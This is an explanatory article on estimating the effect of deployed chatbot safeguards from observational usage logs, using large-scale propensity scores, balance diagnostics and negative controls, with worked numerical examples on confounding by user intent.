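# Estimating the effect of AI safeguards from usage logs, with logged features as proxies for user intent

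## What is being estimated, and how does user intent distort it?

A safeguard is a safety measure in a deployed AI system, such as a stricter model, a warning or a block. Companies that run chatbots often add safeguards and then want to know whether they reduced harm. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the safeguard. A company may not have run one, perhaps because it thought it wrong to withhold a protection from anyone. It still has its usage logs, which record messages, replies, times and account details.

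Usage logs are observational data. Nobody assigned the users to groups, so those who met the safeguard may differ from those who did not in ways that matter for harm. The main worry is intent, meaning what the user is trying to achieve. Someone who wants to build malware is more likely than someone planning a holiday to run into a block on hacking advice, and is also more likely to do damage whether or not the block is there. The logs don't record intent. One proposed remedy, the large-scale propensity score (LSPS), comes from research on medical databases. It adjusts for tens of thousands of logged features at once, in the hope that together they stand in for what nobody measured. Whether it can work depends on how users come to meet the safeguard and on what the analyst wants to estimate.

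### How a safeguard reaches users

Often a classifier, a small automated model that screens text, decides whether a safeguard applies to each request. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, took this approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), queries on some topics would be answered by a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company deliberately made the safeguards broad. At launch they blocked almost all biology queries, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, and the company knew this would frustrate many people with legitimate questions. The users who trigger such a safeguard therefore have mixed intentions. People with harmful aims are probably over-represented among them, but most may still be harmless.

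Users can also choose their safeguards, or apply to have fewer. In November 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. The contrast between treatments is therefore unusually clean, but the two groups of users differ. Anthropic vets the organisations that get Mythos, so a lower rate of misuse among them would not be evidence that Fable's safeguards do harm. If the company measured harm by counting suspicious-looking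 requests, the distortion could run the other way, because professional defenders write exploits as part of their job.

Differences between users can't distort a benchmark comparison of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because both versions face the same tasks. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But this result measures success at research tasks, and none of the tasks come from users who intend harm.

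The remaining option is to turn on a safeguard for everyone at once. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), responses that fell short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common, an estimate based partly on real traffic. When a change reaches every user, intent doesn't affect who gets it. But no one is left without it, so researchers have to compare usage before and after the change, and the users may have changed in the meantime. A news story or the start of a school term can change what people bring to a chatbot. OpenAI cautions that its estimates of how common conversations with people in distress are may shift as its methods mature and its users behave differently.

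### Which change is the safeguard?

OpenAI's release also changed several things at once, and adjusting for user intent can't separate their effects. Along with the new model, the company widened access to crisis hotlines, re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. For self-harm and suicide, OpenAI reports an estimated 65% fall in substandard responses as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model". Because this estimate covers the combined changes, an engineer can't use it to decide whether the re-routing was worth keeping.

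The effect also depends on the comparison model. For conversations about severe mental health symptoms, the company's 65% estimate from recent traffic is relative to the version of GPT-5 released that August. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on a set of challenging conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired responses. The two figures do not conflict, because they use different comparison models and different conversations.

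The bundling problem also affected an outside audit that controlled the prompts. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbot products with conversations that try over several turns to draw out harmful content. It sent identical attacks to ChatGPT's public app and to its API, the interface through which other software connects to the model. The attacks succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 38% through the app. User intent cannot explain this 24-point gap, because the attacks were the same. The app has extra protections, but it also served different models, mostly GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5, while the API served GPT-5.3-chat. Steel and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gap comes from the protections, the models or both.

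For some purposes the bundle is the right thing to study. Steel and colleagues argue that a regulator should care about the deployed product as a whole, including the company's choice of which model to serve. A company deciding whether to keep one component needs a narrower definition of the treatment, and that definition must stay fixed over time. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable's biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks (switches to the weaker model) by about 85% in the company's tests. An analyst who pools logs from July and September under the label "biology safeguard" averages over two quite different treatments.

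### Units, index time and outcomes

A study also has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or accounts, and the design of the safeguard narrows the choice. ChatGPT's safety routing works message by message and the switch is temporary, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Fable's fallback lasts longer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks run on every request, but once one causes a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Until then, every message gets the weaker model whatever it contains, so the conversation is the more natural unit for Fable.

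User intent is a reason to choose a unit of analysis larger than the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks benign by itself. A study of single messages or conversations would classify the later request as harmless. OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. The notes help the chatbot but complicate the statistics, because what a user writes in one conversation can change the treatment in the next, and the usual methods assume that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Using the account as the unit avoids most of this problem, though one person can open several accounts.

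Index time is the moment from which a unit counts as treated or untreated. The analyst measures features before it and outcomes after it. In a conversation that Fable's classifiers interrupt, the obvious index time is the first fallback. An uninterrupted conversation has no fallback, so the analyst must assign an index time, for instance after the same number of messages. A careless choice can make the two groups incomparable. Suppose the unit is the account and the analyst sets the index time for untreated accounts at sign-up. An account has to be in use to trigger a classifier, so the treated group would consist of active users, while the untreated group would include people who signed up and never came back.

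The split between before and after also guards against adjusting for something the safeguard caused. Anthropic tells users whose requests trigger a fallback that editing the message before retrying often helps, so the mild wording of the later messages may be a result of the safeguard. If the analyst adjusted for that wording as though it were a fact about the user, the estimate would miss part of the safeguard's effect.

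The outcome a company can count is rarely the harm itself. OpenAI's 65% to 80% figure refers to replies that did not fully meet its written standards, so it describes the model's behaviour without showing what happened to the people who read those replies. The events of interest are also rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and it warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers substantially.

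### Two potential outcomes, one observed

Once the analyst has fixed the safeguard, unit, index time and outcome, the effect has an exact definition. Let A = 1 if a unit meets the safeguard and 0 otherwise, and let Y = 1 if a harmful event follows and 0 otherwise. Each unit has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the safeguard and Y(0) without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Each unit goes through only one of the two, so nobody can observe this effect.

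Averages over many units are easier to estimate, and two matter here. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the expected difference in outcome between applying the safeguard to every unit and applying it to none. It is relevant to deciding whether to extend a safeguard to everyone. The effect on the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], averages the same difference over only the units that received the safeguard, so it measures what the safeguard achieved where it was applied.

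*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to argue that many engineering decisions about large language models (LLMs) are causal questions, such as which data to train on and which model should answer a given query. Developers often answer these questions using logs from earlier versions of the system, which did not act at random. One of the paper's examples is a router, which sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, the average scores in the logs make the larger model look worse than it is. Fable's fallback is also a router, and it picks the model based on how risky the request looks.

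### The plain comparison in numbers

A hypothetical service has 100,000 accounts, and the account is the unit of analysis. Of these accounts, 5% have harmful intent. The safeguard reaches 60% of them and 10% of the rest. It halves the risk of a harmful event in both groups, from 20% to 10% among accounts with harmful intent and from 0.2% to 0.1% among the others. The expected counts are as follows.

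| | Accounts with safeguard | Harmful events | Accounts without safeguard | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | 3,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Other accounts | 9,500 | 9.5 | 85,500 | 171 |
| All accounts | 12,500 | 309.5 | 87,500 | 571 |

An analyst who cannot see intent has only the bottom row, where the risk is 2.48% (309.5 / 12,500) with the safeguard and 0.65% (571 / 87,500) without it. The risk ratio is about 3.8, so the safeguard appears to almost quadruple harm. It actually halves harm, and the correct ratio is 0.5.

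The error comes from the different mix of intent in the two groups. Accounts with harmful intent make up 24% of those that encountered the safeguard and 2.3% of those that did not. Without the safeguard, the 12,500 treated accounts would have produced 619 harmful events, a risk of 4.95%, which is 7.6 times the risk in the untreated group. The safeguard halved that ratio to 3.8. In this population, a safeguard would have to prevent about 87% of harmful events before a plain comparison of the two groups showed any benefit.

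A larger sample would not correct the ratio. With a hundred million accounts it would still be 3.8, with a narrower margin of error. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about automated judges that favour long answers. Without unbiased human ratings for comparison, more judged examples make the estimate more precise but don't remove its bias.

The two averages defined earlier also differ in this population. If no account encountered the safeguard, there would be 1,190 harmful events, and if every account did, there would be 595, so the average effect is a fall of about 0.6 percentage points. Among the treated accounts, the safeguard reduces harmful events from 619 to 309.5, a fall of about 2.5 percentage points. Both reductions are by half, but the effect on the treated is about four times as large in absolute terms because the safeguard disproportionately reached the accounts with the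 most harm to prevent. A report that a safeguard prevented 25 harmful events per thousand accounts could therefore be accurate for the accounts it reached but a poor forecast of the effect of extending it to the rest.

### When would the logs be enough?

Intent is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the outcome and which accounts get the safeguard. If the logs recorded intent, the analyst could easily correct for it by comparing accounts with the same intent. The outcome rates with and without the safeguard are 10% and 20% among accounts with harmful intent, and 0.1% and 0.2% among the others. Weighting these rates by the two groups' shares of the population, 5% and 95%, gives 0.595% with the safeguard and 1.19% without it, which is the correct ratio of 0.5.

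This works under two conditions. Within each group, whatever else determines which accounts meet the safeguard must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, or another confounder remains. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated accounts, so that there is something to compare. This second condition is called overlap. It is defined in terms of the propensity score, which is the probability of receiving the treatment given the measured features, e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x). With intent as the measured feature, the score is 0.6 for accounts with harmful intent and 0.1 for the others. Overlap requires the score to be strictly between 0 and 1 for every set of features that occurs, so it fails if a classifier blocks all requests of a certain kind.

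Without the intent column, the estimate depends on what the other columns contain. If the only measured feature were unrelated to intent or to exposure, such as whether the account number is odd or even, the propensity score would be 12.5% for every account, and adjusting for it would leave the ratio at 3.8. Features that carry some information about intent should do better. It is hard to know how much they carry, even when the log holds the full text of every request, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could send the same words. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to prevent, and that the blood pressure drug captopril grew out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

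In their discussion of routing, Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context suffice for backdoor adjustment, which means comparing like with like on measured variables to block the influence of confounders. If they do not suffice, the researchers suggest exploring other approaches, such as partial identification, which gives a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. Their paper proposes a research program and does not test whether the logged data suffice. The confounder in their router example is the difficulty of the query, which a reader can at least guess fairly well from the text. The user's intent may not appear in the text at all, so there is less reason to expect the logs to suffice for a safeguard than for an ordinary router.

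## How does adjustment with tens of thousands of features work?

Medical databases leave out important facts too. An insurance record lists diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, but it may not show how frail a patient looked when the doctor chose a drug. Researchers traditionally pick a few dozen likely confounders by hand and adjust for those. Large-scale propensity score (LSPS) adjustment instead puts every available feature from before treatment into the propensity model. *Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small* (Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, 2026) describes LSPS as the standard propensity-score method in Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a research collaboration that works with many health databases.

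*Adjusting for indirectly measured confounding using large-scale propensity score* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-step procedure. The analyst removes features that look like instruments, fits the propensity model, checks that the groups overlap, matches or stratifies the units and checks their balance, and then estimates the effect. The procedure requires a table with one row per unit and one column per feature, which the analyst first has to build from the chat logs.

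### Turning logs into features

Medical researchers build features mechanically from the codes in a patient's record. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) compared 17 treatments for depression, using the same families of features throughout: demographics, risk scores, and one or more variables for every diagnosis, drug, procedure and measurement code. The comparison of two antidepressants, duloxetine and sertraline, had 59,038 features. Chat logs have no standard codes, but an analyst could build similar families of features from them.

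| Feature family | Examples from before the index time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | Account age, country, paid plan | Reveals little about the user's purpose |
| Usage counts | Conversations per week, uploaded files | Heavy users have more chances to trigger any classifier |
| Topic indicators | Whether the account has discussed chemistry or coding | Labels can change when the company updates its topic model |
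| Classifier scores | Highest earlier score for biology or hacking risk | May almost determine who meets the safeguard |
| Words | Whether each of 30,000 words or phrases has appeared | Most are rare |
| Embeddings | Average of the number lists by which a model represents messages | Single numbers have no plain meaning |

Most medical features are yes/no variables. When laboratory values are missing, Zhang and colleagues record which tests the doctor ordered rather than guess the values, because the choice of tests is itself informative. The chat equivalent would be to record whether an account ever uploaded a file, even if the company no longer has the file. Counts and embeddings need rescaling before they go into the same regression as yes/no variables, because the penalty described below depends on each feature's units.

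The features come from a look-back window, which is a period before the index time. Zhang and colleagues used 365 days for drugs and diagnoses, and excluded patients with a shorter history. The same rule would remove every chatbot account less than a year old, including any a banned user had just opened. A 30-day window would keep more of these accounts but give less information about each. The window has to be the same length for both groups, or the group with the longer window will seem to have discussed more topics.

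The index time is harder to choose for a safeguard than for a drug. In OHDSI's usual design, patients in both groups start a drug, so everyone has a first prescription date. Untreated accounts have no such date. One solution is to match each account that meets the safeguard on a given day with comparison accounts that were active that day, had existed for about as long and had not yet met it. That day becomes the index time for all of them. Some comparison accounts will meet the safeguard later. Dropping them would use information from the future and leave a comparison group of unusually harmless users. The analyst can instead keep them and stop counting their outcomes when they meet the safeguard, but this also causes bias if riskier accounts tend to meet it sooner.

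Analysts also need to decide whether to include the text of the message that triggered the safeguard. That message comes just before the index time and may be the best evidence of intent in the log. But the classifier acted on it, so including its text could leave no untreated accounts that resemble the treated ones.

### Fitting the propensity score

The analyst first looks for instruments to remove. These are features that predict treatment but affect the outcome only through treatment, and adjusting for them makes the estimate noisier and can amplify any remaining bias. Zhang and colleagues calculate each feature's correlation with treatment, then use subject knowledge to judge whether the highly correlated ones could plausibly be related to the outcome. If they can't tell, they keep the feature. Suppose a company released its safeguard with a new version of its app, so that the app version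 predicts exposure almost perfectly. The analyst should still keep the app version if people who avoid updates are also more likely to misuse the chatbot, because it then carries information about a confounder.

The remaining features go into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability:

e(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀx))

Here x is the list of an account's features and θ the list of their weights. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise

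L(θ) = Σᵢ [ −Aᵢ log e(xᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ) log(1 − e(xᵢ)) ] + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where i runs over accounts and j over features. The sum over accounts is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. The sum over features is the L1 penalty, also known as LASSO, which grows with the size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Without it, a model with tens of thousands of features could often find some combination that separates treated from untreated accounts perfectly. Every score would then be close to 0 or 1, and there would be nobody to compare.

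The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the analyst chooses it by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, the software divides the accounts into ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures how well it predicts treatment in the tenth, and repeats this for each part and for many values of λ. It then uses the λ that predicted best to refit the model to all accounts.

This selects the model that best predicts who gets the safeguard, which is not necessarily the model that leaves the least bias in the estimated effect. A phrase that only 40 accounts used might be strongly linked to harm and still get a weight of zero because it hardly improves the predictions. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) reports that no tuning criterion is best in every setting, and proposes tests with artificial treatments to detect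 the bias that a given choice leaves.

### Checking overlap

The raw propensity score is awkward for judging overlap because it depends on how common the treatment is. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert it to a preference score F, using the overall share of treated units, P:

ln[F / (1 − F)] = ln[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] − ln[P / (1 − P)]

A preference score of 0.5 means that a unit's features make treatment neither more nor less likely than average. If at least half of the distribution of scores lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the groups are in equipoise, meaning that treatment was reasonably uncertain for many units. If a study fails this test, the analyst looks for an instrument that the first step missed, or treats the result with caution.

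Equipoise makes a comparison possible, but it isn't evidence that the features capture intent. In the running example, P is 12.5%. If the logs recorded intent, accounts with harmful intent would have a propensity score of 0.6 and a preference score of 0.91, and the others would have scores of 0.1 and 0.44. About 76% of treated accounts and 98% of untreated ones would fall inside the range, so the study would pass. It would also pass if the only feature were whether the account number is odd or even, because every preference score would then be 0.5.

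### Matching and balance

The analyst next uses the scores to make the treated and untreated groups comparable. One-to-one matching pairs each treated account with an untreated account that has a similar score, and drops accounts without a close match. Stratification sorts the accounts by score into groups, often ten, and compares treated with untreated accounts inside each group. Weighting counts each account in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment it received.

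These methods can give different answers even when intent is known. In the running example, stratifying by intent and weighting each stratum by its size gives the average effect, a fall of 0.6 percentage points. Matching is meant to estimate the effect on the treated, a fall of 2.5 points, but 1,000 of the 3,000 treated accounts with harmful intent would have no partner because there are only 2,000 untreated ones. The fall among the remaining pairs would be 1.8 points. The risk ratio is 0.5 in each case, so an analyst who reports only ratios would not notice the difference.

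Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, suggest that such distinctions may matter little in practice when the groups overlap substantially. They compared nine versions of matching, stratification and weighting on records of more than 11 million patients with high blood pressure. One-to-one matching and weighting after trimming extreme scores performed best overall, but no method was best in every setting. The running example passes the equipoise check, but its estimates still differ threefold because nearly all the harm comes from a small group.

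To check whether the groups are now alike, the analyst calculates a standardised mean difference for each feature:

SMD = (mean among treated − mean among untreated) / √[(variance among treated + variance among untreated) / 2]

Zhang and colleagues require an absolute value of at most 0.1 for every feature, including those the regression gave zero weight. If any feature exceeds the limit, they discard the study or interpret it with caution. The rule is strict, but large studies can meet it. In the comparison of duloxetine and sertraline, with about 270,000 patients, all 59,038 features were below 0.1 after stratification.

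The limit of 0.1 is a convention. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) found no clear consensus on it and suggests that the acceptable imbalance probably depends on how strongly a feature predicts the outcome. In the running example, intent predicts harm very strongly. If matching left 24% of treated accounts and 19.9% of comparison accounts with harmful intent, the standardised difference would be 0.1, but the estimated risk ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the safeguard would seem to prevent 40% of harmful events when it actually prevents 50%.

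Austin also warns that equal averages are not always enough. Both groups might mention "malware" equally often and "hospital" equally often, while only the treated accounts mention them together. Checking single words would miss this, so an analyst of chat logs should also check some combinations of words.

Once the groups pass, estimating the effect is simple. With matched data, the analyst can compare the groups' rates of harmful events or, if timing matters, fit a survival model to compare how quickly those events occur.

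### Measuring the error that remains

Groups balanced on the measured features may still differ in intent. OHDSI researchers check for remaining bias with negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect. Schuemie and colleagues used ingrown nails, for example, because no depression treatment should cause them. An antidepressant may still be associated with ingrown nails if, for instance, doctors prescribe it mainly to elderly patients, who get them more often. Successful adjustment should remove this association. For a safeguard, a suitable outcome would be something that the same users tend to do but that the safeguard cannot influence.

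One negative control could come out close to zero by luck, so researchers use dozens. Schuemie and colleagues had 52. For each control, the analyst estimates the logarithm of the risk or hazard ratio, which should be zero, and fits a normal distribution to the errors after allowing for chance. Its mean μ is the typical bias and its standard deviation σ is how much the bias varies between outcomes. Empirical calibration then uses this distribution to correct the result for the outcome of interest. If that outcome has an estimate b with standard error s, *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* tests it with

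z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

An ordinary test would use b / s, but calibration shifts the estimate by the typical bias and widens the margin of error to reflect uncertainty about the bias. Calibrated confidence intervals also use synthetic positive controls, which researchers make by adding simulated events to a negative control so that the true effect is known.

Calibration can overturn a result. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, ten of the 22 negative controls were statistically significant before calibration, although none should have been. After calibration, none of the controls were significant, and neither were the associations with any of the eight skin diseases under study.

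Calibration assumes that the bias for the outcome of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases for the controls. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) tested the method on simulated data. In most scenarios, calibrated intervals contained the true effect more often than uncalibrated ones, especially when there was an unmeasured confounder, but calibration did not consistently correct the estimate itself. The results depended heavily on whether the negative controls shared the confounding of the outcome of interest.

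The depression study contains a likely example of negative controls missing a bias. Its results agreed with four of five findings from randomised trials. The exception was the finding that bupropion causes fewer sexual side effects than several other antidepressants. In one database, the calibrated hazard ratio for decreased libido was 1.43 relative to sertraline (95% interval 1.09 to 1.89), so bupropion appeared worse. Schuemie and colleagues suggest that unmeasured characteristics such as sexual behaviour may explain this result. Doctors may choose bupropion for patients who already worry about sexual side effects. A negative control such as ingrown nails would not reveal that bias, and in a safeguard study, negative controls unrelated to user intent would not reveal bias caused by intent.

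### Methods that also use the outcome

LSPS doesn't use the outcome until the last step. The high-dimensional propensity score (hdPS), an older method common in drug research, also starts with thousands of codes but uses the outcome to choose among them. It usually ranks codes by their separate associations with treatment and outcome, keeps a fixed number, often 500, and fits a logistic regression to those. The rationale is that a feature unrelated to the outcome can't confound the comparison and may be an instrument. Zhang and colleagues object that a discarded feature may still carry information about something unmeasured, and that chance can affect which features are chosen when the outcome is rare.

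In *Evaluating large-scale propensity score performance through real-world and synthetic data experiments*, Tian, Schuemie and Suchard (2018) compared LSPS and hdPS on negative controls. One of their studies compared two anticoagulants, using 98,118 features from 72,489 patients. Without adjustment, only 53% of the 95% intervals for 49 negative controls included no effect, the correct answer, and the typical control outcome appeared to be 16% less common under the newer drug. With LSPS on OHDSI's feature set, 90% of the intervals included no effect and the typical bias fell to 2%. With the standard hdPS, 86% did, and the typical bias was about 4%.

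This is only modest evidence for LSPS. The gap between 86% and 90% is two outcomes out of 49, and the LSPS model also had far more features. When Tian and colleagues restricted LSPS to the hdPS features, it also reached 86%. In their other study, of two painkillers, 83% of intervals were already correct without adjustment, and LSPS with all features did no better. LSPS had a clearer advantage in stability. In the painkiller study, hdPS failed to produce an estimate for 12 of 29 outcomes, and adding an L1 penalty fixed this.

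Double machine learning, which comes from econometrics, models treatment and outcome together. Besides the propensity score e(x), the analyst fits a model m(x) that predicts the outcome from the features. In the simplest version, the analyst subtracts each prediction from what happened and measures how the leftover outcome varies with the leftover treatment:

effect = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − e(xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / Σᵢ (Aᵢ − e(xᵢ))²

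The predictions for each account come from models fitted to other accounts, so the models can't have memorised that account's data. With this construction, small errors in either model have only a second-order influence on the estimate. It also gives more weight to accounts whose treatment was hard to predict. In the running example, with intent logged, the formula would give a fall of 1.3 percentage points, which is neither the average effect nor the effect on the treated. Other versions target those two effects directly. But double machine learning, like LSPS, needs the features to account for all confounding, so the second model doesn't help if the features contain no information about intent.

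### Few accounts and rare events

The number of harmful events limits any method that models the outcome. A random sample of 4,000 accounts from the running example would include about 500 that encountered the safeguard and about 35 harmful events. Thirty-five events are far too few to learn how thousands of features relate to harm. The propensity model has those 500 accounts to learn from, which is the main practical reason to use it when outcomes are rare.

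Vereijken and colleagues tested LSPS in small samples by drawing 20,000 patients and splitting them into simulated sites, ranging from five sites of 4,000 people to 80 sites of 250. They fitted a separate propensity model at each site, then pooled the patients to estimate the remaining bias with negative controls. They did this for six pairs of drugs in two databases.

The 0.1 balance rule failed every time the sites had 4,000 people or fewer. Yet adjustment reduced bias in almost all cases, and the small local models usually did about as well as one fitted to the full data. Chance explains much of this contradiction. Austin shows that for two equal groups of n units with no real difference, the standardised difference of a continuous feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(2/n). For two groups of 2,000 this is 0.032, so about 16 of 10,000 such features would exceed 0.1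 by chance. With 500 matched pairs of accounts, about 11% would.

Vereijken and colleagues had better results with a rule that counts only imbalances significantly greater than 0.1. Such a rule can miss a real imbalance in a small sample, so they combined the evidence across sites to gain power, which a company with only one small log cannot do. LSPS did not always work either. For the antidepressants nortriptyline and fluoxetine, substantial bias remained in one database and grew as the sites shrank. Schuemie, Suchard and colleagues found the same pattern for two diabetes drugs at sites of 500 people or fewer in an earlier version of the test, reported in *Evaluating confounding adjustment when sample size is small*.

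Small samples also contain fewer features. *Applied comparison of large‐scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* found 50,391 features in its full population but an average of only about 8,600 in random 0.5% subsamples. In usage logs, a phrase that nobody in the sample used can't contribute to the adjustment.

Rare treatments cause a different problem, because a few people can receive very large weights. In *Which Regularized Propensity-Score and Doubly Robust Methods Are Best Calibrated*, Karim and Hu (2026) measured the resulting error with a plasmode simulation, which keeps the characteristics of real people and generates only the treatment and outcome, so the true effect is known. They used a US health survey, set the effect to zero, and created 1,000 datasets of 4,500 people for each scenario. When about 29% of people had the treatment and a similar share had the outcome,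 all methods had little bias. When only 9.4% had the treatment, the large weights put a simple weighting method off by 0.52 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the average effect in the running example.

Adding an outcome model removed almost all of this bias. The pipeline closest to LSPS combined an L1-regularised propensity score with an outcome model in a doubly robust method, which gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Its bias was below 0.01 points, but its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 92.4% of the time. With a common treatment and an outcome rate of 9.3%, they contained it 92.5% of the time.

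Adjustment may work less well on chat logs than it did in this simulation. The simulation had 167 features instead of tens of thousands, and most of its proxies were only weakly related to treatment, whereas a safeguard's classifier responds directly to what users write. The simulation's rare outcome was also about ten times as common as harm in the running example.

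## When can measured features replace a confounder that was never measured?

LSPS makes treated and untreated accounts alike in their logged features. It also makes them alike in intent only to the extent that those features track intent. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, adjusting for the features removes all the bias from an unmeasured confounder if the features determine it exactly. If they reflect it with error, adjustment removes part of the bias under certain conditions, but the rest can still be large enough to reverse the conclusion.

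### Features that determine the confounder

Zhang and colleagues call a confounder pinpointed if it is a deterministic function of the measured features. With U for intent and X for the features, pinpointability means that

U = f(X)

Any two accounts with the same features must have the same intent, but the analyst doesn't need to know f, what that intent is, or which features indicate it.

Theorem 1 in their paper starts from the assumption that intent and the features together account for all confounding. Among accounts with the same features and the same intent, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

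A ⟂ Y(1), Y(0) | X, U

The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The theorem is that if the features pinpoint U, the analyst can leave U out:

A ⟂ Y(1), Y(0) | X

To prove it, take all the accounts with features x. By pinpointability, they all have intent f(x), so they are the same accounts as those with features x and intent f(x). By assumption, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among accounts with the same features and intent. It is therefore also unrelated to the potential outcomes among accounts with features x, for every x.

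The propensity score behaves in the same way. In general, the probability of treatment given the features is an average over the possible intentions:

P(A = 1 | x) = Σᵤ P(A = 1 | x, u) P(u | x)

Under pinpointability, P(u | x) is 1 when u = f(x) and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to P(A = 1 | x, f(x)), and the score is the same whether or not the model includes intent.

The proof is short because pinpointability is such a strong assumption. The assumption fails if even one vaccine researcher has the same logged features as one would-be attacker. It also has to hold for every unmeasured confounder. If the features pinpoint intent but not technical skill, for example, the estimate will still be biased when skill affects both exposure and harm. Zhang and colleagues also describe the assumption as strong and idealised.

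The theorem concerns accounts with identical features, but with tens of thousands of features, hardly any two accounts are identical. LSPS instead compares accounts with similar scores, which come from a regression that gives each feature a single weight. If intent shows only in particular combinations of features, the regression may give similar scores to accounts with different intentions, and some bias can remain even though the features pinpoint intent.

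Where pinpointability holds, it has two further benefits. Instruments that the analyst failed to remove no longer amplify bias, because no confounding remains. It can also prevent M-bias, in which adjusting for a harmless-looking feature creates an association. Suppose a user's employer affects both which safeguard applies and whether the user works through the API, while the user's technical skill affects both API use and the capacity to do damage. Employer and skill may be unrelated among users in general but related among API users, for instance if people whose employers don't use the API need more skill to start using it. Adjusting for API use would then link the safeguard to harm through employer and skill. If the other features pinpoint either the employer or the skill, adjusting for them breaks this link.

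### Features that reflect it with error

Epidemiologists have long studied the less favourable case, in which the record of a confounder is faulty, because they often have to work with such records, such as a patient's own account of how much they smoke. Sander Greenland's *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) showed that misclassifying a confounder partly removes the ability to control for it. Other researchers came to rely on a more specific version for yes/no confounders, that an estimate adjusted for the faulty record should lie between the crude estimate, which adjusts for nothing, and the true effect.

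The running example shows how incomplete the control can be. Suppose the log contains one yes/no proxy for harmful intent, such as whether the account has ever asked how to avoid detection. The proxy flags 80% of accounts with harmful intent (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other accounts unflagged (its specificity). Its errors do not depend on whether the account met the safeguard or later caused harm. The expected counts are as follows.

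| | Accounts with safeguard | Harmful events | Risk | Accounts without safeguard | Harmful events | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,875 | 240.5 | 8.36% | 5,875 | 328.6 | 5.59% |
| Not flagged | 9,625 | 69.0 | 0.72% | 81,625 | 242.4 | 0.30% |

The safeguard halves harm for every kind of user, yet it appears harmful in both rows, with a risk ratio of 1.5 among flagged accounts and 2.4 among the rest. Flagged accounts make up 8.75% of the population. Weighting the two rows by their population shares gives a risk of 1.39% with the safeguard and 0.76% without it, an adjusted ratio of about 1.8. Adjustment moves the estimate from 3.8 towards the correct value of 0.5, but an analyst who trusted it would still conclude that the safeguard increases harm by about 80%.

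The bias remains because each row still mixes users with and without harmful intent, and the mix differs by treatment. Among flagged accounts, 83% of those that met the safeguard have harmful intent, against 27% of those that did not. Among unflagged accounts, the shares are 6.2% and 0.5%. The flag is too weak a proxy for intent, so meeting the safeguard still predicts intent among accounts with the same flag status.

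Because harmful intent is rare, false positives bias the estimate heavily. The proxy correctly flags 4,000 accounts, but it also flags 4,750 harmless ones. If it flagged every account with harmful intent and its specificity stayed at 95%, the adjusted ratio would be 1.14, so the safeguard would still look slightly harmful. With 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the ratio would fall to 0.79, and the safeguard would seem to prevent 21% of harmful events when it actually prevents 50%.

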